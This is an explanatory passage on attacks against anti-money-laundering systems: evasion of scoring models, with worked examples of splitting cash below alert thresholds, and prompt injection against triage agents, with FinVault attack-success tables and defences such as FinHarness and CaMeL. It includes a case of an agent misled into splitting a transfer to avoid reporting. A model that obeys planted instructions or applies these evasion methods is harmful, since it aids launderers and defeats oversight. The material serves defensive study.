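When a system sends doubtful cases to human analysts, an attacker may try to overload them. Suppose the analysts can review 600 abstentions a month and normally receive 300. A launderer with a network of accounts makes harmless payments that are odd enough to add 1,000 more. The queue now takes more than two months to clear, and it includes the one payment the launderer wants to hide. Managers under pressure might loosen the threshold or close old cases in bulk, and the closures could then become false "cleared" labels in the next training set.

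An attacker can also deliberately trigger a weak fallback. If the agent can't read a document, the bank might apply a simple rule that closes alerts below €10,000. A customer who discovers this has a reason to send illegible scans and keep payments at €9,500. The fallback therefore has to be at least as strict as the system it replaces, or attackers can evade the system's checks by making it abstain.

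A safe default for triage is to leave the alert open and the customer's account working. Closing the alert would help a launderer, while freezing the account would let a business rival disrupt the importer by sending it a few strange payments. Sanctions screening should instead hold an unclear payment by default until someone has checked it, because the bank may not be able to reverse a payment to a listed person.

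Queue limits can stop one source from taking up all the analysts' time. For example, the bank could let any group of connected accounts fill at most a tenth of the shared queue and put the rest of that group's cases in a separate queue. It must not close those extra cases automatically, since an attacker could then hide a payment among them. Analysts can take the largest and riskiest cases first, plus some at random so that small ones don't wait forever. These measures only preserve time for review and don't ensure that reviewers judge the cases correctly.

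The bank should also count abstentions separately by customer group, country, document type and data supplier. A rise in the monthly total from 300 to 330 looks like chance, but if all 30 extra abstentions come from one supplier whose data normally causes 5, the bank should investigate. The cause might be an attack, a new product or a broken feed, and the bank can use the separate counts to decide where to look before it knows which.

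### Metro Bank's missing transactions

In November 2024 the UK's FCA fined Metro Bank £16,675,200 for failing to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion. These made up about 6.0% of the bank's transactions between June 2016 and December 2020, and about 7.6% by value. Most never got through the monitoring system's intake checks.

Metro introduced the monitoring system on 6 June 2016. The system accepted a transaction only if it already held a record of the account, and an account only if it held a record of the customer. A program collected new records from a central data store each day. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record was stamped with the date after the processing day, but the program looked for the date before the processing day. The program therefore skipped the record, and the monitoring system rejected every transaction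 on that account until the record was updated.

This affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion. The fault was accidental, but it didn't affect transactions at random, since someone in a hurry to launder money might well use a new account on its first day. Metro found the fault in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system, and introduced a fix that July. Rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July to 438 in August.

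The rejected records had been going into folders named "Bad Data", where nobody regularly reviewed the accounts and transactions. The monitoring system had in effect abstained tens of millions of times, and these folders were its fallback. They also contained internal transfers that needed no monitoring, which hid how many customer transactions were among them. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018. A senior group agreed in January 2018 to investigate, but then removed the action from its minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated".

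Outsiders could also have caused rejections. The main reasons for rejecting a customer record were missing or incorrect addresses, postcodes and countries. If a new customer's record was rejected for one of these reasons, their transactions went unmonitored. The FCA doesn't describe anyone exploiting this, but customers help to fill in these fields, so a customer could avoid monitoring by omitting or misstating one of them.

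The system rejected old dates, so Metro couldn't load the missing transactions later and had to recreate the monitoring rules separately. A coding error in that work initially left out more than 4,000 alerts. The review ended in 2022, after 15,108 alerts, and led to 153 suspicious activity reports and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports about customers in the review, so they hadn't gone entirely unnoticed.

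Metro lacked a control to reconcile the records sent with the records received. From 17 December 2020, the data store sent a daily count of customer, account and transaction records. Metro compared this count with the total number of records that the monitoring system had accepted or rejected, and a mismatch triggered an email to the financial crime team. The FCA considers that effective reconciliation from the start could have exposed the fault sooner.

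The details of the comparison matter, however. Suppose that on one day the data store sends 1,000,000 transactions, and the monitoring system accepts 940,000 and rejects 60,000:

sent − (accepted + rejected) = 1,000,000 − (940,000 + 60,000) = 0

The totals match, although 6% of the transactions went unmonitored. The skipped account records don't cause a mismatch either, because the program never sent them. A bank therefore also needs an alarm on the number of rejected records and a comparison between the accounts in its main system and those in the monitoring system. When Metro made that comparison in July 2019, it found about 238,000 accounts missing.

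The bank must first exclude internal transfers and other records that need no monitoring from the count, or a large everyday difference will hide a new fault. It should also break the results down by product and account age. A bank-wide acceptance rate of 94% might look tolerable even if the rate is close to zero for accounts opened and used on the same day.

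## Inputs built to mislead scoring models

The fault at Metro Bank let customers escape monitoring without trying to. Where monitoring works, a launderer can arrange payments to get a low score from the scoring model, which security researchers call evasion. Unlike poisoning, evasion does not change the model, and every value the model receives can be true.

### The cheapest change that avoids an alert

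Researchers usually describe evasion as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the data on what a customer really wants to do, *x′* a changed version, *f(x′)* the model's score for it, *t* the alert threshold and *c(x, x′)* the cost of the change. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise c(x, x′) such that f(x′) < t and x′ is feasible

A change is feasible if the attacker can make it in the real world. In an example from *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), a fraudster can change the amount of a transaction but can't make it negative. The changed transaction doesn't have to resemble the original, as long as it achieves the attacker's goal within the budget.

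Here is an invented score for a UK bank, which raises an alert at 1.5 or above:

score = 0.04 per £1,000 of cash + 0.3 per high-risk counterparty + 0.5 for a new account

A customer with a new account pays in £20,000 in cash and deals with two high-risk counterparties:

0.04 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.9

The customer now moves £12,000 of the cash to a linked account, perhaps a relative's:

0.04 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.42

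If the relative's account is also new and has no high-risk counterparties, it scores 0.98. Neither account triggers an alert, although the cash and the people behind it are the same. If the bank scores the linked accounts together, the total is 1.9 again, which triggers the alert.

The customer could also drop one counterparty, but that gives 1.6, which isn't enough. Dropping both gives 1.3 but may defeat the purpose of the scheme. Waiting until the account no longer counts as new gives 1.4 and takes only time, whereas a relative may want a fee and could talk to the police. For each feature, a defender can estimate how much money, time and risk it would take to lower the score by just over 0.4. The model is only as hard to evade as the easiest of these changes, so a feature that is hard to fake adds little if faking an easy one lowers the score enough.

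### Why finance differs from images

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker typically changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, explain why card fraud doesn't fit this pattern. A thief chooses the purchase amount and may know some fixed facts about the card, but usually doesn't know the transaction history of the card or of the shop's terminal. Each attempt is a real transaction that may get the card blocked, while someone attacking an image model can often practise thousands of times beforehand.

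Researchers disagree about whether an altered transaction has to look innocent to a person. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) tries to make altered transactions hard for human operators to spot. Lunghi and colleagues consider this unnecessary because investigators see only the few transactions that the system flags. Money laundering falls between these two positions, because nobody looks at a payment that raises no alert, but an analyst may read the whole account history months later because of a different payment.

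Financial data also has to be internally consistent. A bank calculates features such as the number, total and average of a customer's payments over the past week. An attack program that adjusts each number separately might produce three payments totalling €900 with an average of €500, which is impossible. Company accounts have similar constraints. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Raff and colleagues that altered simulated company reports to raise earnings and lower a fraud score while keeping the statements consistent. With access to the model's internal calculations, the attack achieved both aims about half the time.

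### What attackers achieved in experiments

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, simulated an attack within such limits. It used about a million real transfers from one banking group, dated 2012 to 2015, and added synthetic frauds. The simulated thief had taken over a customer's account, knew a month of its history and could choose only the amount and timing of transfers. The thief trained a substitute model on the older half of the data and made only the transfers that this model passed, while the bank's detectors used the newer data.

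In one scenario the thief tried to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, for a total of €4 million. Of the transfers made, 63% evaded a random forest and 100% evaded a logistic regression model. But the random forest caught at least one transfer in 93% of the attacks, while the logistic regression model caught none. The thief got about €0.65 million against the random forest and €2.3 million against the logistic regression model. The share of transfers that evade detection can therefore make a detector look much worse than it is, since one caught transfer may expose the whole scheme.

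Partial knowledge of the system barely helped. Knowing how the bank calculated its features raised the evasion rate against the random forest from 63% to 65%. No model caught a thief who had a complete copy of the detector, so a bank should guard against insiders and vendors leaking the whole system. A launderer would have an easier time than this thief, because launderers know their own account history and can spend months building it.

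Lunghi and colleagues used simulated card transactions to measure how much an attacker's success depends on which features the attacker can change. An attacker who imitated genuine customers and could set every feature evaded a random forest 86% of the time. When the attacker could not change the customer and terminal histories, the rate fell to 26%. The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so imitation gained the attacker little under that restriction.

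They then tried a program that learned by trial and error from whether each transaction went through. Still without access to the histories, it averaged 97% success over 4,000 attempts against a neural network but 28% against the random forest. The two detectors had performed almost equally well on ordinary frauds, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. However, half of the simulated transactions were frauds, a far higher share than a bank sees.

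The newest evidence on money laundering concerns graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, and judge each payment partly by those around it. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attacked such a model on two synthetic data sets. They assumed a launderer who knew everything about the model but could only redirect illicit payments to other accounts already involved in laundering, without changing the amounts, dates or senders.

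The researchers measured PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds illicit payments without flagging legitimate ones. PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth as the launderer redirected up to half of the illicit payments. Redirecting 5% or less lowered it by less than 5%, and random redirection lowered it much less than planned redirection. A real launderer wouldn't know the model this well, but could open new accounts or change amounts, which the experiment didn't allow. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a bank.

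### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't see the bank's model can build a substitute, find input changes that mislead it, and hope they also mislead the real one. This often works because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns, but measured success rates vary widely.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered fraudulent card transactions to evade a logistic regression model, cutting the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered transactions they then tried on a random forest, 34 evaded that model too. *Foe for Fraud* takes this 94% rate as evidence against relying on a mixture of model types.

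The experiment let the attacker change values that a real thief couldn't, though. It shifted every column by 2.2, including 28 anonymised columns that each combine many of the original facts about a transaction. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moved by 2.2 seconds, so almost all of the change was in columns that a thief can't set. They also didn't check whether any real purchase could produce the new combination of values. The experiment also trained both models on the same data, which an outsider would rarely have.

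Carminati and colleagues found much less transfer with standard image-style attacks. Even assuming an insider who could write the calculated features directly into the bank's system, the best method succeeded 99.3% of the time but transferred only 16.1%. By contrast, *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that 86.1% of the loan application changes it found using a neural network also worked on a random forest. The changes were subject to some limits on what applicants could alter, but the figure counts only applications on which the two models had originally agreed.

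A bank can't assume that any one of these success rates applies to it, but it can ask which columns the attacker changed, whether a customer could have changed them, and where the substitute model's training data came from. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) finds that most earlier attacks on tabular data ignored the relationships between features, so many older success rates are suspect.

Replacing a scoring model with a language model won't necessarily stop evasion. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that simpler substitute models were better on average for building attacks that transfer to other models. In tests on network traffic, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that attacks built with logistic regression as the substitute evaded language-model classifiers about half the time, as often as attacks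 built with a more complex substitute.

### Making evasion expensive

The bank can start by giving more weight to features that customers can't easily alter, such as the past behaviour of the accounts that send them money. The fall from 86% to 26% in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can help a lot against a thief. It helps less against a patient launderer, who can build up a respectable history or buy an old account. Giving more weight to account age also produces more alerts about honest new customers.

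Linking accounts prevents the easiest trick in the invented example. Banks can link accounts that share an owner, phone, device or address, or that often pay each other, but they will also link some innocent people. Suppose two sisters share an address, and each has £11,000 in cash and one high-risk counterparty. One has a new account and scores 1.24, and the other scores 0.74. Their combined score of 1.98 triggers an alert. The bank could show the analyst both the separate and combined scores, so that the analyst doesn't treat a weak link as proof.

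A single bank can't link accounts its customers hold elsewhere. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation for central banks, worked with the Bank of England to test analysis across a whole payment system. On synthetic data for 1.8 million accounts, the analysis helped find 12% more illicit accounts and improved detection of previously unknown patterns by 26%, according to Electronic Payments International. An earlier BIS project reported finding up to three times as much laundering in complex schemes as separate, rule-based monitoring did. The two projects used different comparisons, and sharing customer data between banks raises legal and privacy problems that neither project's figures reflect.

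Constraints on how the score may move can prevent another trick, burying suspicious payments among harmless ones. The imported-machinery company from the earlier example scored 0.62, partly because 4 of its 10 payments went to high-risk countries. If it adds ten small domestic payments, that share falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the score drops to 0.50, below the bank's threshold of 0.6. Zeng and colleagues describe tests by Fursov and colleagues in which attackers without access to the models misled them more than 80% of the time by changing only one or two transactions.

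A common constraint is that the score may never fall when a risky feature rises. This wouldn't help here, because the share of high-risk payments really did fall. The bank would have to use the number or value of high-risk payments instead and ensure that an extra payment can never lower the score. Large honest businesses would then get higher scores, since their many ordinary payments would no longer count in their favour. The constraint also doesn't prevent splitting, since the linear score already obeys it and the customer with £20,000 still got through.

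Independent rules can catch what the model misses, for example by raising an alert whenever linked accounts receive more than £15,000 in cash in a month. Each rule has to use information that the model lacks, or the same change to the input may get past both. Every rule also creates more alerts, and customers can learn a fixed limit over time.

Limiting how often attackers can probe a model slows their learning. When Lunghi and colleagues let their trial-and-error program set every feature, its success rate against the random forest averaged 15% over the first 300 attempts and 75% over 4,000. Against the neural network, it averaged 72% over the first 300, so a limit on attempts can't protect a model that is easy to evade. A bank can't limit payments the way a software company limits queries, but it can count near-identical attempts across linked accounts, keep scores out of customer messages,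 and delay its reply when a payment looks suspicious. These measures also mean that honest customers wait longer and get vaguer explanations.

### Reviewing cases just below the threshold

If every change has a drawback for the evader, they will want to stop as soon as the score is low enough, so evasion may leave a cluster of cases just below the threshold. Suppose 400 customers a month score between 1.3 and 1.5, and analysts spend 50 hours reviewing a random 100 of them, at half an hour each. If 12 turn out to be suspicious, the whole band probably contains between 26 and 70 such customers, and the bank has a good reason to lower the threshold.

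U.S. Bank did this kind of review and then ignored the results. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, the bank limited its alerts to suit a staff of about 30 investigators. It sampled cases just below the alert thresholds, and in November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review of the suppressed alerts produced 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million.

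FinCEN doesn't suggest that these customers knew the limits or tried to stay under them. The case shows that a lot of suspicious activity can fall below a threshold simply because the bank set it too high. Before reviewing activity below a threshold, managers should agree on what result would make them lower it and who would handle the extra alerts.

A statistical test can look for deliberate clustering without anyone opening a file. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) devised one in *Searching for Smurfs* to find launderers who split large payments to stay under a secret limit. The test sorts payments by size, fits a smooth curve to those far from the limit, and uses the curve to estimate how many payments to expect near it. It then adds the surplus just below the limit to the shortage just above it.

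For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 payments just below the threshold and 800 just above it, but the bank finds 1,060 and 770, the excess of 60 and the shortfall of 30 add up to 90. In a data set of 50,000 payments that is 0.18%, which Jensen and colleagues' simulations suggest could be chance. Their test detected splitting in every simulation where it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it detected splitting in two of three versions with 250,000 transactions and in none with 50,000.

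The test found no sign of splitting in real payments from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank where Jensen worked. This is mildly reassuring about leaks, but launderers who don't know the limit, or who stay well below it, leave no cluster for the test to detect. The customer in the linear example could move £16,000 instead of £12,000 and score 1.26, outside the band that analysts review. The bank could find that customer only by sampling randomly across all scores.

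### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered examples designed to mislead it as it learns, and trains it to answer them correctly. It worked well in Heijmans and colleagues' laundering test. A model trained against a launderer who redirected 20% of illicit payments lost no more performance when the launderer redirected half of them than the original model lost to random redirection. Its performance on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Training against 10% redirection gave weaker protection on the data set where the researchers compared the two.

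Other results are more mixed. On a separate set of artificial payment patterns, an attack cut the PR-AUC of Heijmans and colleagues' model from 99% to 80%, and adversarial training restored it to only about 88%. Zeng and colleagues report that Pandey and colleagues reduced attack success on card fraud models by roughly 40%. Paladini and colleagues reduced losses by using artificial frauds in training, but false alarms increased. Most of this research, including the benchmark *TabularBench* (2024), concerns neural networks, while many banks use regression or decision trees.

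For those banks, the choice of model and features may matter more. Random forests did much better than the alternatives in several of the tests above, although *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* found that small changes designed using most other models could evade random forests too. A bank should test its own candidates against changes its customers could make before paying for special training.

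Adversarial training also can't supply information that the model never receives. After moving £12,000, the customer in the linear example has £8,000 in cash, two high-risk counterparties and a new account. An honest customer with the same three values also scores 1.42. If the model scores each account on its own data alone, no amount of training will let it flag one without flagging the other.

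## Wrong outputs from language models and agents

Suppose the importer's payments do trigger an alert, and the triage agent has to explain them. Its context holds a letter from the importer, an invoice, old case notes and an entry from a company register. Some of this text may have been written to mislead the agent, and a document that would change the conclusion may be missing. The remaining defence is to control what the agent writes and does after reading the text.

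### The errors that matter

The worst error in alert triage is a false clearance, in which the agent recommends closing an alert about real money laundering. This often results from a smaller error in the note, which may omit a fact, such as how new the sending company is, or include a figure or legal clause that the model invented. In one hypothetical example from the FINOS framework, a chatbot wrongly exempts a transaction from reporting and cites a clause of the US Bank Secrecy Act that doesn't exist. In another, a system explains who can get a loan but omits the exceptions in the policy it retrieved.

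Agents can also take wrong actions. An agent may call the wrong tool, or call the right one with the wrong customer number or dates. It may also approve something beyond its authority, for example by closing an alert that only an investigator may close.

Models make these errors even without an attacker. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested 22 models, up to GPT-5, on 29 kinds of financial task. The models were better at choosing a tool (a rating of 3.86) than at filling in its parameters (3.21), and they mixed up units and got numbers wrong when filling them in. On compliance questions they used the right terms but often gave vague aims where the law imposes a specific duty, and their answers on risk control left out critical points. Scores were 15.4 points lower on tasks with several steps than on single steps. However, most of the tests limited the models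 to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of context and 512 tokens of output, so the test settings may have caused some of the omissions.

### Attacks and mistakes leave similar records

Suppose the agent's note states that the €48,000 payment matches an invoice for machine parts. The importer may have forged the invoice, or hidden an instruction in its letter that made the model report a match. The model may also have invented the match or confused two invoices. In each case the file contains the same sentence, and the log shows the agent using its normal tools with its own valid credentials. Attackers have reason to keep the record looking normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest that tested attacks meant to work without the user noticing.

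An investigator can learn more by running the case again with one item removed, such as the letter. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single repeat proves little. If the agent recommends closing the alert in 18 of 20 runs with the letter and in 4 of 20 without it, the letter probably caused the recommendation. If it recommends closing in 18 of 20 runs either way, something else is the cause. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the letter was meant to deceive, because an honest letter with a good explanation should change the recommendation too. The bank can only run this test if it has kept the exact text the model read, the tool results, and the versions of the model and its instructions.

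### FinVault: 856 attacks on financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an attacker can induce such errors. The researchers built 31 simulated workplaces, covering tasks such as loan approval, identity checks at a crypto exchange and the review of international transfers. Each has a database the agent can change, a set of tools, permission checks and an audit log, so the researchers could judge an attack by its effects as well as by the agent's words.

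The researchers derived 107 vulnerabilities from real regulatory cases. Of these, 37 involve compliance violations, 30 fraudulent approvals, 19 bypassed permissions, 13 information leaks and 8 evasion of the audit trail. The researchers attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

Giving the agent a fictional role was the most successful technique, working 33% of the time on average across the ten models. Forged system notices and hypothetical questions each worked 31% of the time, and appeals to emotion or urgency 28%. Impersonating someone in authority worked 25% of the time, while inserting ready-made tool parameters and gradually raising the demands over several messages each worked 23%. Disguising the request in a code such as Base64 worked least often, at 21%.

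Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks adapted to finance are much more dangerous than purely technical ones. Their figures don't support this very well. The two techniques they class as adapted to finance, impersonation and emotional appeals, average 26%, and the two they class as prompt injection average 27%.

They report two main measures. The attack success rate is the share of all 856 attacks that worked. The vulnerability rate is the share of the 107 vulnerabilities that at least one of the eight techniques exploited.

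| Model | Attack success rate | Vulnerability rate | Attack success in the "Compliance & AML" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% | 52.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% | 32.8% |
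| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 11.5% |

The vulnerability rate matters more if attackers can keep trying. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest attack success rate, but its 57 failures were spread over 28 vulnerabilities, whereas the 63 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected only 22. If each attack on Haiku had an independent 6.7% chance of success, eight attempts would exploit a vulnerability this often:

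1 − (1 − 0.067)^8 ≈ 43%

The measured rate is 26%, so the successes cluster in particular weak spots. A bank can find those weak spots in testing and fix them with a rule or a smaller set of tools.

Nine of the ten models did worse in the column for compliance and anti-money laundering (AML) than on average, but that column doesn't measure the tasks closest to alert triage. The paper's list of scenarios puts the analysis of suspicious transactions in the credit group and the review of international transfers in the securities group, and the percentages fit the 192 attacks as grouped in that list. The compliance group contains identity checks at a crypto exchange, but also trading strategies, tax planning and the sale of insurance. Yang and colleagues also suggest that insurance is easier to attack than lending because its rules leave more discretion, yet none of the four scenarios listed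 under insurance is about insurance.

FinVault's attackers send their requests directly to the agent, as a customer or colleague might. The importer can reach the triage agent only through documents and payment references, so the rates there may be higher or lower.

Filters did poorly on the same attacks. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often (44%) than attacks (37%).

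### FinHarness: checks around the agent

A bank can also check each action before the agent carries it out. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, built a system that does this and tested it on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

Before each tool call, ordinary code gives the user's request a risk score between 0 and 1, based on signs such as large amounts, pressure and references to approvals that don't exist. It also scores the proposed tool call for dangerous parameters or skipped checks, and uses the higher of the two scores. It then adds up the scores of the last five steps. If the total exceeds 1.0, the stronger model, gpt-4o, judges the call; otherwise, gpt-4o-mini does.

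In one example, an attacker with a fake invoice kept the score of each step at 0.22. The total was 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, which triggered the stronger judge. A judge can allow a call, block it or mark it as uncertain. An uncertain verdict adds the warning signs to the agent's context, and the agent can then refuse, change its plan or pass the case to a person. Here, the agent passed the case to a person.

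| Protection | Successful attacks (of 107) | Legitimate requests approved (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 41 | 44 |
| The same, plus eight written safety principles | 30 | 41 |
| gpt-4o judges every step | 19 | 39 |
| FinHarness | 16 | 42 |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 9 | 40 |
| LlamaFirewall, strict setting | 6 | 28 |
| Adapted version of GuardAgent | 3 | 9 |
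| Adapted version of InferAct | 1 | 9 |

FinHarness cut the attack success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. The difference between FinHarness and a plain gpt-4o judge (16 successful attacks against 19) could easily be chance. FinHarness mainly saves calls to the stronger judge, making 138 compared with 646 when it always used that judge. GuardAgent and InferAct, two other published defences, stopped nearly every attack but approved only 9 legitimate requests, too few for the agent to be useful.

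Even with no added checks, the agent approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate requests. A harness can't fix that, and a bank that looked only at the loss of 2 approvals might overlook how much work the agent leaves for people.

The timing of the check also matters. When the judge decided only after seeing each tool's result, the system approved 50 legitimate requests, but 21 attacks succeeded and the judge could no longer stop a transfer. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and didn't test attackers who knew the scoring rules. In a separate set of attacks, FinHarness let through 6 of 24 direct injections, while a plain gpt-4o-mini judge let through 2.

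### What newer models change

FinVault and FinHarness tested no models from the second half of 2026. More recent results come from tests of agents in general. In the public contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker would succeed on average once in 200 attempts. Someone who sends instructions in one-cent payments could afford that many, although a bank should notice so many strange payments.

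In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models without added defences, each on 949 combinations of task and planted instruction. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones may still work. The security company Gray Swan has repeatedly run a public contest for such attacks, up to August 2026. Its scenarios include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A bank can ask vendors how their models performed in the contest.

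Newer models thus follow planted instructions much less often than FinVault's figures suggest, but they still often make errors when nobody is attacking them. *FinTradeBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash led Vals Finance Agent v2, a test of agents on financial work, with 61.44% accuracy. The test doesn't cover alert triage, but a bank should expect a growing share of its agent's mistakes to be ones that no attacker caused.

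### Checking what the agent writes

Suppose Monday's alert deserves investigation, but the agent recommends closing it. The company that sent the €48,000 is three weeks old, and its only director also runs the firm that received most of the money on Tuesday. Whether software can detect this error depends on how the agent went wrong.

The simplest control is to replace the free-form note with fixed output fields. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, had models choose between dismissing, monitoring and escalating an alert, state their confidence, list the evidence for and against, and propose next steps. Code can reject a form that has a missing field or a recommendation that isn't on the list. This would stop an alert from being closed on a vague assurance with no evidence attached, but it doesn't test whether the entries are true.

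Ordinary code should then recalculate every figure. Suppose the agent justified the closure by writing that only a quarter of the money left the account on Tuesday. The payment records show two outgoing payments, of €31,500 and €12,000:

(31,500 + 12,000) / 48,000 = 91%

The agent had missed the larger payment, and the closure fails the check. The check works only if the code selects the payments itself, by account and date. If the model supplies the list, it can leave out the €31,500 again, and the code will correctly calculate 25% from incomplete data.

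The next check matches each claim to its source. The model gives a reference for every claim, and code verifies that the passage exists, belongs to this customer and contains the names, dates and amounts in the claim. This stops a closure based on an invented exemption, because the code finds no such clause in the bank's policy store. Checking that a real passage supports the claim is harder and usually requires another language model, which can make its own mistakes. A forged invoice passes both checks if its text supports the claim.

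Torres and colleagues tested such checks on synthetic money-laundering alerts. They compared a model that saw only the alert and its transactions with a full system that retrieved evidence, verified references and figures, and sent faulty answers back for correction. The share of references that pointed to real evidence rose from 62% to 98%. Errors in figures fell from 11% to 3%, and invented policy from 14% to 2%. Retrieval alone accounted for more than half of each improvement.

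The full system also removed an important piece of evidence and ran the model again to check whether the explanation changed as it should. The explanation changed correctly 76% of the time, compared with 57% for a system with retrieval but no such tests. In the remaining cases, the model may have chosen its conclusion first and added references afterwards.

These tests and corrections need several extra model calls for each alert. Torres and colleagues suggest reserving the full process for ambiguous alerts and those with the highest scores. That would save money, but a customer who had kept the score low would then get the weakest check. Torres and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and real case files are messier than synthetic ones, so a bank would have to repeat the measurements on its own closed alerts.

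### Rules and permissions outside the model

Ordinary code can enforce limits on closures, just as it can enforce rules about provenance. For example, the case system could refuse to close any alert above €25,000 without an investigator, or any alert with an unresolved sanctions match. The code has to read the amount and the match from the bank's records and ignore the agent's description of them. These checks stop approvals beyond the agent's authority, but not bad recommendations that fall within the rules.

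Least privilege means giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires. In FinVault's scenario for international transfers, the agent could override a sanctions match by setting a parameter, and it had a tool for splitting one transfer into several. A message posing as a technical test led an agent to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten, which would have avoided the report required for large amounts. An agent that reviews transfers needs neither ability, and removing both would have stopped the attack however the model responded to the message.

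The triage agent can only search and write a note, but code can restrict it further by filling in the customer number and dates for each search, so that it can't look up the wrong company by mistake. This is worth doing even where nobody expects an attack, because Ding and colleagues found parameters to be a weak point. However, an agent confined to one customer can't trace money to another customer's account, so the bank needs a controlled way to widen the search.

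### Separating reading from acting

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed a version with two language models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. This approach would work as follows in alert triage.

1. A planner, which sees only the bank's request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a short program. The program might fetch the payments and the importer's letter, find out which invoice the letter mentions, look up that invoice and fill in the form.
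2. A reader, which has no tools, answers the program's questions about the letter.
3. An interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the bank's policy. It could, for instance, refuse to send customer data to an outside address.

A hidden instruction in the letter can distort the reader's answer, but it can't add a tool call, because the instruction never reaches the planner. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test that includes banking tasks.

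Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across their five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Every remaining success happened when one agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another, which then trusted it. A bank would have this problem if its triage agent pasted a summary of the letter into a request to a separate research agent. Passing such text through a separate data channel reduced the success rate to zero.

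*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed in a set of industrial maintenance tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. Running costs also rise. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a related defence that isolates planning from tool descriptions, and found that it used about 1.4 times as many tokens as no defence.

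Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write its program before seeing any data, and can't add a step when something unexpected turns up, which is often what matters in an investigation. In other runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued anyway. A triage agent could request ninety days of payments, receive thirty and find nothing suspicious. Ordinary code can catch this by comparing the dates requested with the dates received.

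CaMeL also leaves the importer a way to get the alert closed. The planner's program has to include a choice, such as recommending closure if the letter explains the payment and escalation if it doesn't. The importer only has to write a letter that the reader accepts as an explanation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks between paths that the planner has already approved.

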